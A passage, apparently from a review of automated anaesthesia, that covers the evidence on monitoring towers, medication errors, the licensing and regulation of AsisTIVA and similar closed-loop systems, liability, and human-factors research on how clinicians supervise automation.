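One reason may be that the tower rarely intervened. Its staff sent advice after reviewing 27% of its cases and contacted the room about an alert in 6.5%. In a sample of contacts, the clinicians followed the recommendation about half the time. If calls about alerts prevented a fifth of kidney injuries among the patients concerned, the rate across the whole group would drop from 7.1% to about 7.0%, a difference that no trial of this size could distinguish from chance. The tower may also have influenced care in the control group, since many of the hospital's anaesthesiologists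 took turns working in the tower and treated patients in both groups.

These are reasons to think that an alert can occasionally help an individual patient, but they are poor reasons to pay for a tower, because a hospital would be buying the whole service, including the alerts that nobody acts on. TECTONICS also does not support supervising several automated anaesthetics from a control room. Every operation kept its usual anaesthesia team in addition to the tower, so the trial did not test what would happen if the tower replaced someone.

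### Medication errors

Anaesthesiologists choose, prepare and give drugs themselves, often within seconds and without the pharmacist's check that a ward prescription would get. Estimates of how often this goes wrong depend heavily on whether anaesthetists report their own errors or observers record them. Webster and colleagues (2001) asked anaesthetists in New Zealand to report on every case, and they reported about one drug error per 133 anaesthetics. Nanji and colleagues (2016) put observers in operating rooms in Boston. Across 277 operations and 3,671 drug administrations, they recorded 193 errors or harmful drug effects (5.3% of administrations) and judged 153 of them preventable.

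That figure covers very different events. Missing or faulty labels were the most common kind of error, followed closely by wrong doses, and then by failures to give a needed drug. An unlabelled syringe usually harms nobody by itself, but it makes picking up the wrong syringe more likely. The third kind includes failing to treat a dangerous blood pressure, the failure HPI is supposed to prevent.

A barcode scan is the obvious check against giving the wrong drug. Merry and colleagues (2011) randomised 1,075 operations in New Zealand to conventional methods or a new system in which a computer read the syringe's barcode and spoke the drug's name before the injection. The system also included prefilled syringes, colour-coded labels and tidier drug trays. There were 9.1 errors per 100 administrations with the new system and 11.6 with conventional methods. Most of these were errors in the written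 record, and the reduction in errors in giving drugs could have been due to chance. Anaesthetists who consistently scanned first and kept the voice on made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial can't separate the barcode's effect from that of the trays and labels.

Wrong doses are harder to catch with a barcode, because the right syringe can still deliver ten times too much of the drug. Software that uses the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function could warn about the dose if the anaesthesiologist enters the dose before injecting. Nanji and colleagues reviewed the errors in their study and judged which ones measures of this kind might have prevented. Their estimate assumes that the warning appears in time and that the anaesthesiologist heeds it, but in TECTONICS clinicians followed only about half of the advice.

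The evidence is better for using alerts to prevent late or forgotten treatment, where staff may need only a reminder. Nair and colleagues (2010) used electronic alerts and feedback to staff to raise the rate of timely preventive antibiotics to nearly 100%. The HPI trials likewise suggest that a warning with a protocol can shorten hypotension. In both cases the software improved the timing of treatment, which is easier to show than a benefit to the patient.

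Closed-loop control prevents some of these errors, such as forgetting to adjust propofol, but it can't identify the drug in the syringe. A barcode check at the pump might have caught the reversed remifentanil and rocuronium pumps in the Japanese licensing trial, though nobody has shown that it would.

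## Systems in clinical use: licensing evidence and conditions

The patient with the reversed pumps was one of 123 people randomised in the trial supporting AsisTIVA, a system that doses propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium automatically. Nihon Kohden developed it with the University of Fukui, and Japan approved it in 2022. A regulator has to decide whether such a system keeps BIS on target, and also which patients may have it, who may run it and what the manufacturer still has to find out once sales begin.

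### AsisTIVA's licensing trial

The trial ran at five Japanese hospitals in 2020. Researchers assigned 63 patients to AsisTIVA and 60 to anaesthesiologists who adjusted the same three drugs by hand. The main outcome was the share of time from incision to final suture during which sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate. The regulator, PMDA, gives the definitions and results in its review.

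| Effect | What counted as adequate | AsisTIVA | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | BIS of 35 to 55, or the anaesthesiologist's judgement when the signal was poor | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain relief | No sudden 20% rise in systolic pressure and heart rate | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | Exactly one twitch on the train-of-four test | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| All three together | | 87.2% | 65.2% |

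Most of the 22-point gap comes from muscle relaxation. For sedation and pain relief alone, the gap is 6 points (96.1% against 89.9%). The muscle criterion was strict, because two twitches counted as a failure just as four did, although many operations can go ahead with two. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* calls muscle relaxation less important than the other two effects and suggests automating it only in operations that need it.

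The pain criterion was so lenient that both groups scored above 99%. The researchers also ignored any jump in blood pressure and heart rate in the five minutes after patients received a drug that acts directly on the circulation. The trial is therefore little help in judging whether AsisTIVA gives the right amount of remifentanil.

The researchers aimed to show only that AsisTIVA was non-inferior to manual dosing, meaning no more than 5 percentage points worse. They explain that they chose this goal because some anaesthesiologists might fear for their jobs if automated systems became practical. AsisTIVA was clearly better at holding the targets, but PMDA concluded only that it managed anaesthesia at a level similar to conventional care, because the trial's protocol did not aim to show more.

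Fewer patients had adverse events with AsisTIVA (54 of 60, against all 60 with manual dosing), and the paper's abstract reports this as a significant difference. This is weak evidence that the system is safer, because by far the most common event was pain from the operation itself, which 48 patients reported with AsisTIVA and 55 without. Insomnia was more common with AsisTIVA (six patients against two), as was delirium (two against none), but chance could explain either difference. The researchers ruled out AsisTIVA as a cause of every event except headache, fever and insomnia in three patients.

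To keep patients from waking, the software never sets the propofol target below 1.4 micrograms/ml, or 1.0 in patients aged 80 or over, but this minimum also makes excessively deep anaesthesia more likely. In one patient, BIS was often under 35 even at the minimum. An anaesthesiologist could have lowered the dose further, so in this case the limit reduced the protection against deep anaesthesia that is supposed to be the system's main advantage.

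### The reversed pumps

The published paper mentions the patient with the reversed pumps only as someone in the automatic group who "was discontinued during surgery". PMDA gives the reason and adds that the researchers left the patient out of the efficacy analysis. The exclusion hardly affects the main result, because even if the patient had scored zero, AsisTIVA's average would have been 85.8% instead of 87.2%.

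Loading rocuronium into the remifentanil pump could endanger a patient. In the trial, AsisTIVA patients received remifentanil at 0.5 micrograms/kg/min for about five minutes before any propofol. For a 60 kg patient and the standard 0.1 mg/ml solution, the pump runs at 0.3 ml a minute. At that rate, a syringe of rocuronium, which comes at 10 mg/ml, would deliver 3 mg a minute, or 15 mg by the time the propofol started. That is about 40% of the dose used for intubation, given to someone who is still awake. PMDA does not record how much of either drug the patient in the trial received.

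People can make the same mistake with pumps they set by hand, and PMDA lists no malfunctions of AsisTIVA in the trial. To assess the safety of the whole arrangement, a hospital therefore needs to count set-up errors as well as software faults.

The connection between pump and patient is another weak point. When PMDA asked how an anaesthesiologist would take over in an emergency, Nihon Kohden replied that AsisTIVA displays a message if communication fails or the software malfunctions, and that the anaesthesiologist should respond to a faulty pump or monitor when that device's own alarm sounds. But the label of one pump that AsisTIVA can drive, *テルフュージョンシリンジポンプＳＳ型３ＴＣＩ* (2018), warns that the pump cannot detect a disconnected line and has no alarm for a needle that has slipped out of the vein. In either case the propofol does not reach the brain, so BIS rises and the loop increases the infusion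 rate. AsisTIVA's BIS alarm should then sound, but the anaesthesiologist will find the cause only by checking the line and the arm.

### What the regulator accepted

Nihon Kohden presented AsisTIVA partly as a response to a staff shortage. Japan has about 11,700 anaesthesiologists for 2.38 million operations under general anaesthesia a year, or roughly 200 each, and rural hospitals struggle to recruit. PMDA was not persuaded that the system would shorten working hours, since an anaesthesiologist has to supervise it throughout. The agency also noted that the trial had not shown fewer human errors, although it accepted that automating some tasks might reduce them.

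PMDA called the safety data insufficient. The trial covered a limited range of operations, half of the AsisTIVA operations lasted no more than 135 minutes, and only two AsisTIVA patients were in class 3 (severe disease) on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health. PMDA thought the controller would probably work whatever the patient's class, but it would not assume that the system was safe in class 4 (disease that constantly threatens life) or above. It also excluded pregnant patients, heart and major vessel surgery, and operations in which staff deliberately cool the patient.

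These exclusions differ from the trial's. The trial excluded nursing women and patients having a nerve block, but PMDA allowed both groups on the condition that the label says they had not been studied. Clinicians may also use AsisTIVA for class 3 patients, although the evidence for this group came from two people.

PMDA also questioned Nihon Kohden about using AsisTIVA with other drugs. The company argued that the system corrects for their effects, for example by giving less propofol if a different painkiller lowers BIS. That works only if BIS tracks the depth of anaesthesia, which it may not do with ketamine. PMDA accepted that the immediate risk of a wrong dose was low but found it unclear whether the system could maintain the right dose when drugs interact. It told the company to warn users that no evidence supports such combinations.

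PMDA also objected to the name in Nihon Kohden's application, "Robotic Anesthesia Software". It said that "robot" could suggest a machine that replaces the anaesthesiologist, and that people often use the word for something with its own sensors and motors, which this software lacks. The name first became "Syringe Pump Control Software for Robotic Anesthesia". A government committee then removed the word "Robotic", and the approved name is "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

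A condition of approval requires users to have enough knowledge and experience, follow guidelines from the professional societies, and learn through seminars or other means how the system works and what to do in an emergency. The English translation refers to anaesthesiologists, but the Japanese original, PMDA's *審議結果報告書* (2022), which takes precedence, uses only the word "physician" (医師). Who may run the system therefore depends in large part on the guidelines.

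### AsisTIVA since 2022

Nihon Kohden had not planned a formal safety survey after approval, but PMDA required one lasting four years and eight months. That period ends in spring 2027 if counted from August 2022, so the final results are not yet due. The plan is to enrol 150 patients, half of them in class 3, at two hospitals.

According to PMDA's review, the sample size is based on the trial, in which 5% of AsisTIVA patients had an event that the system might have caused. If the true rate is 5%, a group of 59 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such event, and allowing for dropouts raises this to 75 patients in each half of the survey. But the events in the trial were complaints like headache and fever. For a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, such as awareness during surgery, there is only a 14% chance that the whole survey will include even one case. The survey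 should improve knowledge of common problems in class 3 patients, but it is too small to reveal much about rare, serious harms.

Tokushima University (2025) announced that its hospital had used AsisTIVA in more than 200 operations since April 2024, so ordinary use has already exceeded the survey's planned size. The university reported stable anaesthesia and less work for the anaesthesiologists, but a press release is weak evidence for either benefit. The university also said that AI determines the doses, whereas PMDA describes a control method that imitates part of what anaesthesiologists do and involves no new principle. For example, the software calculates the propofol dose from an S-shaped curve that it fits to the patient's own BIS readings.

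Better evidence may come from *AsisTIVA の有効性に関する疫学臨床研究*, a Hiroshima University Hospital study of the system's effectiveness. It uses anaesthetic records and data on complications from patients anaesthetised there between October 2024 and March 2029, and is due to finish in March 2030.

### Concert-CL and end-tidal control

*Anesthesia management using ROP-1680 AsisTIVA* (Kawanishi, Yonezawa and colleagues, 2025) describes AsisTIVA as the only automated program to have achieved "both practical and commercial viability". It reports that three university hospitals (Tokushima, Tohoku and Fukui) were certified to use the program. Three hospitals are limited support for such a claim, and at least two other products are evidence against it.

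The first is Concert-CL, from the Chinese company Veryark. It adjusts propofol to keep BIS on target, and Liu, Li and colleagues tested it in their trial of 180 patients. Concert-CL has the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, so AsisTIVA is not the only closed-loop intravenous system to have reached the market. This doesn't disprove the claim about commercial viability, because a CE mark doesn't show that hospitals buy the product. A safer claim would be that AsisTIVA is unusual in automating three drugs at once.

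End-tidal control is a stronger counterexample if "automated program" includes inhaled anaesthetics. The anaesthesiologist sets target concentrations of anaesthetic vapour and oxygen for the end of each exhaled breath. The anaesthesia machine measures both and adjusts the vaporiser and fresh gas flow until the readings match the targets. Without end-tidal control, the anaesthesiologist sets the vaporiser and flow, monitors the exhaled concentration, and repeatedly corrects the settings as the concentration drifts with the body's uptake of the drug.

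GE HealthCare had sold end-tidal control outside the United States for about a decade before the FDA approved it in 2022, and Getinge and Dräger make similar systems. MASTER-Anesthesia, a randomised American trial that compared automatic with manual control of the gas concentrations, supported the approval. That outcome is even further from the patient's recovery than time in the BIS range, because it measures the drug's concentration, not its effect. Reductions in gas costs and greenhouse emissions are easier to show. Tay and colleagues (2013) found both in an Australian hospital that used automatic control, which lets the machine run safely at lower flows.

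End-tidal control is also simpler than BIS-guided control. The analyser measures the vapour directly, so the machine doesn't have to estimate anything from brain activity, and the lungs can remove excess vapour within minutes. If the machine loses a valid gas reading, it leaves automatic control and the anaesthesiologist sets the flow and vaporiser manually. But an accurately maintained concentration can still be wrong for the patient. The machine will hold sevoflurane at 2% even if the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, until the anaesthesiologist lowers the target.

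### Why SEDASYS left the market

SEDASYS, from a Johnson & Johnson company, gave propofol for sedation during colonoscopy and examinations of the stomach. It was designed to let the endoscopy team sedate a healthy patient without an anaesthesiologist at the bedside. It monitored oxygen, breathing and whether the patient responded to a spoken request and a vibrating handset. The automation worked mainly in the safer direction, because SEDASYS could reduce or stop propofol by itself but a clinician had to decide to increase the dose.

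Pambianco and colleagues (2011) compared SEDASYS with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients. In the SEDASYS group, oxygen levels fell less severely and patients recovered faster. The FDA had nevertheless refused to approve the system in 2010. Propofol has no antidote, and a dose meant for light sedation can stop a sensitive patient's breathing, so the main worry was whether a team without an anaesthesiologist could rescue such a patient. When the FDA approved SEDASYS in 2013, it limited the system to fairly healthy adults and required that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available.

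Johnson & Johnson stopped selling SEDASYS in 2016 because of poor sales, not reported harm. Restricting the device to light or moderate sedation made it safer but less attractive to the many endoscopists and patients who preferred deeper sedation. Having to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby also reduced a hospital's savings. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that SEDASYS was dangerous, but so few hospitals used it that rare harms would have been hard to detect.

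### What regulators ask of the supervisor

SEDASYS was meant to let a team work without an anaesthesiologist in the room, whereas AsisTIVA may run only under an anaesthesiologist's supervision. PMDA breaks this supervision into three abilities: recognising that the automatic mode can't manage the patient, understanding the doses the system has been giving, and switching to manual control. It relies mainly on training to ensure that anaesthesiologists have these abilities. The trial did not test any of the three separately, although its planners expected that about 5% of patients would be switched from automatic to manual control.

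In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA puts more of the burden on design. It asks manufacturers to consider whether users might rely too heavily on the automation or lose track of what it is doing, and to test whether typical users can operate the device safely. The guidance is not binding. Its closest Japanese counterpart, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *次世代医療機器評価指標の公表について* (2021), lists points to consider when evaluating closed-loop devices and explains that they are not legal standards.

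The FDA's approach seems better suited to failures that build up unnoticed. Anaesthesiologists can learn in a seminar which button restores manual control, but a seminar can't ensure that they notice a misleading BIS reading two hours into an uneventful operation. A simulator test with that fault would at least show how many users miss it. Training is still necessary because no designer can anticipate every fault.

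Professional societies add rules about who must be present. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists has published standards for the hospitals and physicians that use automated anaesthesia, according to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*. The society's *術中低血圧予測モニター使用指針* (2023) restricts even a less automated technology, monitors that predict low blood pressure, to hospitals certified for anaesthesia. The user must be a specialist, or a less senior certified physician working under one, and must stay in the operating room.

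The two technologies are also meant for different patients. The society reserves the prediction monitors for adults in class 3 or above who are having longer, riskier operations, while most of the evidence for AsisTIVA comes from classes 1 and 2. This makes sense if the main concern is software errors, since a wrong automatic dose is more dangerous to a frail patient than a false warning. But there is least evidence on closed loops for the sickest patients, who have the most to gain from a good one because they need the most frequent adjustments.

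### Who is liable

If a supervised closed loop harms a patient, the anaesthesiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer could each be responsible. In the United States, a court would ask whether the anaesthesiologist met the standard of care, which includes noticing and correcting a bad dose. Suing the manufacturer can be harder because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. SEDASYS and end-tidal control both went through that approval process.

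The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has tried to move some of the responsibility away from them. Its 2019 policy on AI in health care, which has no legal force, holds that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for harm directly caused by a system's failure. It also holds that anyone who forces doctors to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks should be liable for the resulting harm.

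It would also be difficult to apply to a system like AsisTIVA, which changes doses without confirmation but may run only under supervision. A manufacturer could cite the word "Assisting" in the approved name to argue that the anaesthesiologist remained in charge. That argument is fair when the pump visibly stops and nobody responds, but much weaker when the patient is getting the wrong dose while BIS reads a steady 45 and no alarm sounds, because the anaesthesiologist then has little chance of noticing.

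## Why supervising a machine may weaken attention and skill

An anaesthesiologist's chance of noticing a wrong dose while the BIS stays steady depends partly on how well people supervise machines in general. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problems with such supervision. Bainbridge was a psychologist writing mainly about process plants. Her five-page paper reports no original experiment, but its claims can be tested.

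She argues that engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult part. Operators used to get practice from the easy part, so automating it removes practice they still need. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than normal.

Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while novices wait for feedback and swing above and below the target. She thought gain and timing were the first skills to fade without practice. In anaesthesia, gain is how much extra propofol to give at a BIS of 62, and timing is how long to wait before changing the dose again. An anaesthesiologist who was out of practice might overshoot like a badly tuned controller, then struggle to tell whether the swings came from the patient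 or from their own dosing.

Supervisors can also lose familiarity with the current process or patient within a single shift. Plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An anaesthesiologist who has adjusted propofol by hand for an hour has learned, for example, that this patient's blood pressure drops sharply after a small increase in dose. One who has supervised a closed loop may have to discover that during an emergency. This could happen to an expert on their first day with the system, so researchers can test for it in one afternoon, whereas the loss of skill takes months or years to show.

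Bainbridge also argued that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That limit comes from laboratory vigilance tests, in which people stared at a display with nothing else to do, and it may not apply in an operating room, where more is going on. Her remark that people can write down numbers without noticing them probably does apply there. She pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a noradrenaline loop maintains blood pressure during bleeding, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

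### Passive watching and complacency

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the short-term loss in a navigation task. An expert system made a varying share of the decisions, then failed. Volunteers with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Automation mainly reduced volunteers' understanding of the situation, not their perception of the data. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. In the operating room, an anaesthesiologist might correctly report that BIS is 50 and propofol is running at 8 mg/kg/h, without having noticed that only 6 mg/kg/h was needed for the same BIS an hour ago. Endsley also lists poor vigilance and changed feedback as causes of such lapses.

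*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a 1993 experiment, volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it.

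Automation bias also affects experts. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared these two errors when an aid first failed. With the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), the first error would be giving noradrenaline for a false alarm, and the second would be ignoring a falling blood pressure because the score is still low.

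Checking a machine less often isn't necessarily complacent, though. Suppose each check costs attention worth *c*, the loop goes wrong without an alarm λ times an hour, and each hour of undetected error does harm *h*. If checks are *T* hours apart, an error lasts *T*/2 on average before the anaesthesiologist finds it. The cost per hour and the interval that minimises it are:

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \qquad T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

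A loop that goes wrong a hundredth as often therefore needs checking only a tenth as often. If one device needs a check every two minutes, a device that is a hundred times more reliable needs one every 20 minutes, and complacency means waiting longer than that. But a hidden bleed does more harm with every minute, so checks should be more frequent than the formula suggests. Clinicians also can't determine the failure rate from experience, because the true rate could still be one in 100 after 300 uneventful cases.

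### More automation, harder falls

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of a task, from gathering information through to carrying out the action, or did more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is:

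$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three degrees of automation can be compared in three pairs. If performance is better with more automation in every pair, tau is +1. If it is better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
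| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Human-factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence is strongest for the improvement in routine performance. The workload result fell short of statistical significance, and situation awareness worsened in only five of the 11 experiments, improved in two and did not change in the rest. Tau also doesn't measure how large any of these effects were.

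The pattern was clearest in six experiments that compared automation of information with automation of action, where tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin, appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains how to rank warnings by how automated they are. A general alarm is less automated than one that names the problem, which is less automated than one that also recommends a response. HPI on its own is therefore on the information side. Assisted Fluid Management is on the action side because it recommends a treatment, and so is HPI with a fixed treatment protocol. A closed loop is more automated still, and TCI ranks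 below it because the anaesthesiologist chooses the target concentration. If the meta-analysis is right, adding a protocol makes an HPI monitor more useful while it works but also makes the anaesthesiologist more dependent on it.

The boundary might lie one stage later, between choosing an action and carrying it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment with 30 people in which automating the choice of action reduced workload and improved situation awareness. Recovery after a failure was worse when people no longer carried out the action themselves. This favours software that chooses a dose and waits for the anaesthesiologist to give it. However, Bainbridge cites a study in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer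 as well.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the study had only eight crews per condition and didn't measure routine performance. The operators' ratings did fit the theory. But Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in real settings, and they called its relevance to such work an open issue.

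Their main objection was that the failure occurred in the simulated plant, where a valve stuck, while the computerised procedures that helped the operators kept working. The surgical equivalent is a patient who bleeds while the closed loop works as designed. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a loop acting on a false BIS value. It may still apply to bleeding under a noradrenaline loop, because that loop hides the problem, which computerised procedures would not normally do.

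### The case for freed attention

People who favour closed loops can accept much of this and still expect patients to be safer. Each manual adjustment takes attention from the rest of the patient, because the anaesthesiologist has to read the monitor, choose a dose, reach for the pump and remember to look again a few minutes later. Bainbridge herself says that manual operators notice abnormal changes in the variables they control but may be just as bad at noticing changes in others. An anaesthesiologist absorbed in the propofol dose may know exactly how BIS has changed but not notice the suction canister filling. Most of the experiments measured awareness of the automated task, so awareness of everything else could have improved without the results showing it.

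Fatigue strengthens this case. In the opinion article *The Nemesis Effect in Healthcare*, the anaesthetist Prineas (2026) describes fatigue as a significant cause of clinical errors. A controller follows the same rule at any hour. In the other Berlin experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) tested volunteers who had been awake for more than 20 hours. Decision aids still helped them diagnose faults, and they checked the aids more carefully than when they were rested. But the extra checking made them worse at a second task, so it used some of the attention the aids were meant to free.

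Reducing fatigue doesn't guarantee better safety. Prineas writes that European limits on working hours left doctors less tired, but that an overall gain in safety has been hard to demonstrate. Shorter shifts also meant more handovers and less time for training. Closed loops could have a similar side effect if hospitals responded to the lower workload by giving each anaesthesiologist more patients.

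Even with one patient, freed attention can go to the wrong place. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from partly automated cars. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. For an anaesthesiologist, looking away from the pump is good if they look at the surgical field instead, but bad if they look at a phone. Both theories hold that automation moves attention away from dosing, but they differ on where it goes and whether the anaesthesiologist will need what they have stopped noticing.

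| Situation | Prediction if passive supervision weakens awareness | Prediction if freed attention goes to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | The anaesthesiologist can't explain the current dose and misses a slow rise in the infusion rate | The anaesthesiologist notices events outside the loop, such as blood loss, sooner |
| The loop stops and an alarm sounds | Manual dosing starts late and overshoots | The anaesthesiologist has attention to spare and recovers quickly |
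| A false reading, with no alarm | The wrong dose continues for longer than it would with manual dosing | The anaesthesiologist sees that the patient doesn't match the number |

Each theory could be right about a different row, so an experiment that measures only workload during routine maintenance can't decide between them.

### Asiana 214 and the limits of the aviation comparison

The best-known evidence that supervisors lose track of automation comes from aircraft accidents. In July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed. The crew assumed the autothrottle was still controlling it. Airspeed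 fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) uses the crash, in which the autothrottle wasn't broken, to show how pilots can rely on automation they have misconfigured. The closest equivalent in anaesthesia would be a closed loop that has switched to a fixed propofol rate while the anaesthesiologist believes it is still responding to BIS.

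The accident also gives some support to the argument from fatigue, because the US National Transportation Safety Board named the crew's fatigue as a contributing factor, along with inadequate training and the complexity of the automation. A single crash can't show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because nobody investigates the landings that an autothrottle kept safe. Ong and colleagues note that airline passenger death rates have halved every decade, though aviation also changed in many other ways.

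Supervision is in some ways harder for an anaesthesiologist than for a pilot. One 777 responds to thrust much like another, so a pilot can learn its behaviour in advance. Patients vary more, and an anaesthesiologist learns how a particular patient responds partly by dosing them. Pilots also have to train for failures, and Ong and colleagues give the European requirement as 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Anaesthesiologists who supervise closed loops have no equivalent quota of certified simulator hours, and Japan's approval of AsisTIVA calls only for seminars or other training.

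The anaesthesiologist may also be the only person supervising the loop, whereas an airliner has at least two pilots. That difference may matter less than it seems, since the three pilots in the Asiana cockpit noticed the low speed too late.

Anaesthesiologists often have time to correct an error. The Asiana crew had seconds to recover, while a wrong propofol dose usually takes minutes to do harm. Bainbridge thought manual takeover was workable when a process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening, but there may not be time for that when a patient is bleeding fast.

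Anaesthesiologists also do far more of their work by hand than airline pilots, who may spend hours in cruise between take-off and landing. They manage the airway, start and end each anaesthetic, and treat problems that the closed-loop system doesn't cover. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, and a system that takes over only after induction gives anaesthesiologists similar practice with every patient. But they don't learn how much propofol a patient needs two hours into an operation by putting in a breathing tube. Systems such as ACTIVA also automate the drug doses during induction, so an anaesthesiologist who used one for every patient could keep excellent airway skills but almost never adjust propofol by hand.

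## Experiments on anaesthesiologists' attention and workload

Most of the experiments behind these theories tested students who were not caring for patients. There is less research on anaesthesiologists at work, and very little of it involves a closed loop. This research does give a fair picture of how attention fails when anaesthesiologists give the drugs themselves, which is the baseline that a closed loop has to improve on.

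### Attention without automation

German anaesthesia societies help run a database to which hospital staff can report errors and near misses anonymously. Schulz and colleagues analysed 200 consecutive eligible reports from 2013, about half of them from anaesthesia and the rest from intensive care, recovery rooms, transports and similar settings. Two experts identified the critical action in each report, such as giving the wrong drug, and judged whether faulty situation awareness had led to it. They judged that it had in 163 reports (81.5%).

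| Level of the error | Share of all 200 reports | Share of the 163 awareness errors | Share in an earlier study of 143 aviation incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 38.0% | 46.6% | 76.3% |
| Comprehension | 31.5% | 38.7% | 20.3% |
| Projection | 12.0% | 14.7% | 3.4% |

Anaesthesia and intensive care had relatively more errors of comprehension than aviation. Schulz and colleagues suggest that less standardised training and experience may explain this. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anaesthesiologist has to look for information. But that difference would seem to predict more errors of perception in anaesthesia, not fewer.

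In one report, a nurse had mixed up the pumps for propofol and remifentanil, much as happened in AsisTIVA's licensing trial. The pump display showed the drug's name only in small print. The team noticed that the first syringe of remifentanil had lasted for hours despite a high infusion rate, which pointed to the mix-up.

Both sides of the dispute over automation can use these figures. If anaesthesiologists often miss things because they are busy, a closed loop that frees their attention could prevent some errors of perception. But in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, supervising a machine mainly reduced the volunteers' comprehension, and failures of comprehension are already common in anaesthesia.

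The split between the levels is uncertain, however. In 90% of reports, the two experts agreed on whether there was an awareness error, but they agreed on its level in only 67%, compared with about 36% agreement expected by chance. They also assigned linked errors to the lowest level, which inflates the first row of the table. For example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and so nobody realised that the patient's oxygen was falling, the experts recorded only an error of perception.

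The 81.5% is also a share of reports, not of all anaesthetics, so it doesn't show how often situation awareness fails in practice. Staff choose what to report, and they are less likely to report emergencies or severe complications that might end in court. The database's editors then remove details to protect anonymity. A similar analysis of 100 Spanish incidents, described in Hospital Healthcare, found situation awareness errors in 65%. Because the method requires so much judgement, the evidence can't support a much more precise claim than that most reported incidents involve these errors.

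Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. *Anesthesia personnel's visual attention regarding patient monitoring* (Roche, Maas and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which clinicians looked at the patient monitor only about 5% of the time during real cases. *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor* (Garot, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) puts a typical glance at one to two seconds. At those rates, a clinician would look at the monitor once every 20 to 40 seconds.

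In the simulations that Roche and colleagues analysed, clinicians looked at the monitor for 31% of the time. Most of the scenarios were emergencies, which partly explains the difference, but people in a simulator also expect something to go wrong and probably watch more closely than they would during a routine operation. The lapses that researchers want to study may therefore not occur in a simulator.

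Many clinicians already have attention to spare during routine operations. Slagle and Weinger (2009), in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, observed 172 operations in San Diego and saw the clinician reading in 60 of them, for about a quarter of the maintenance phase. Reading included anything from medical records to novels. Workload was lower while clinicians read, but they responded to a red warning light as quickly as when they were not reading, in slightly under 30 seconds on average. Slagle and Weinger think reading might even help by preventing boredom. However, the clinicians chose when to read, presumably when the patient was stable, so the study can't show that reading is harmless.

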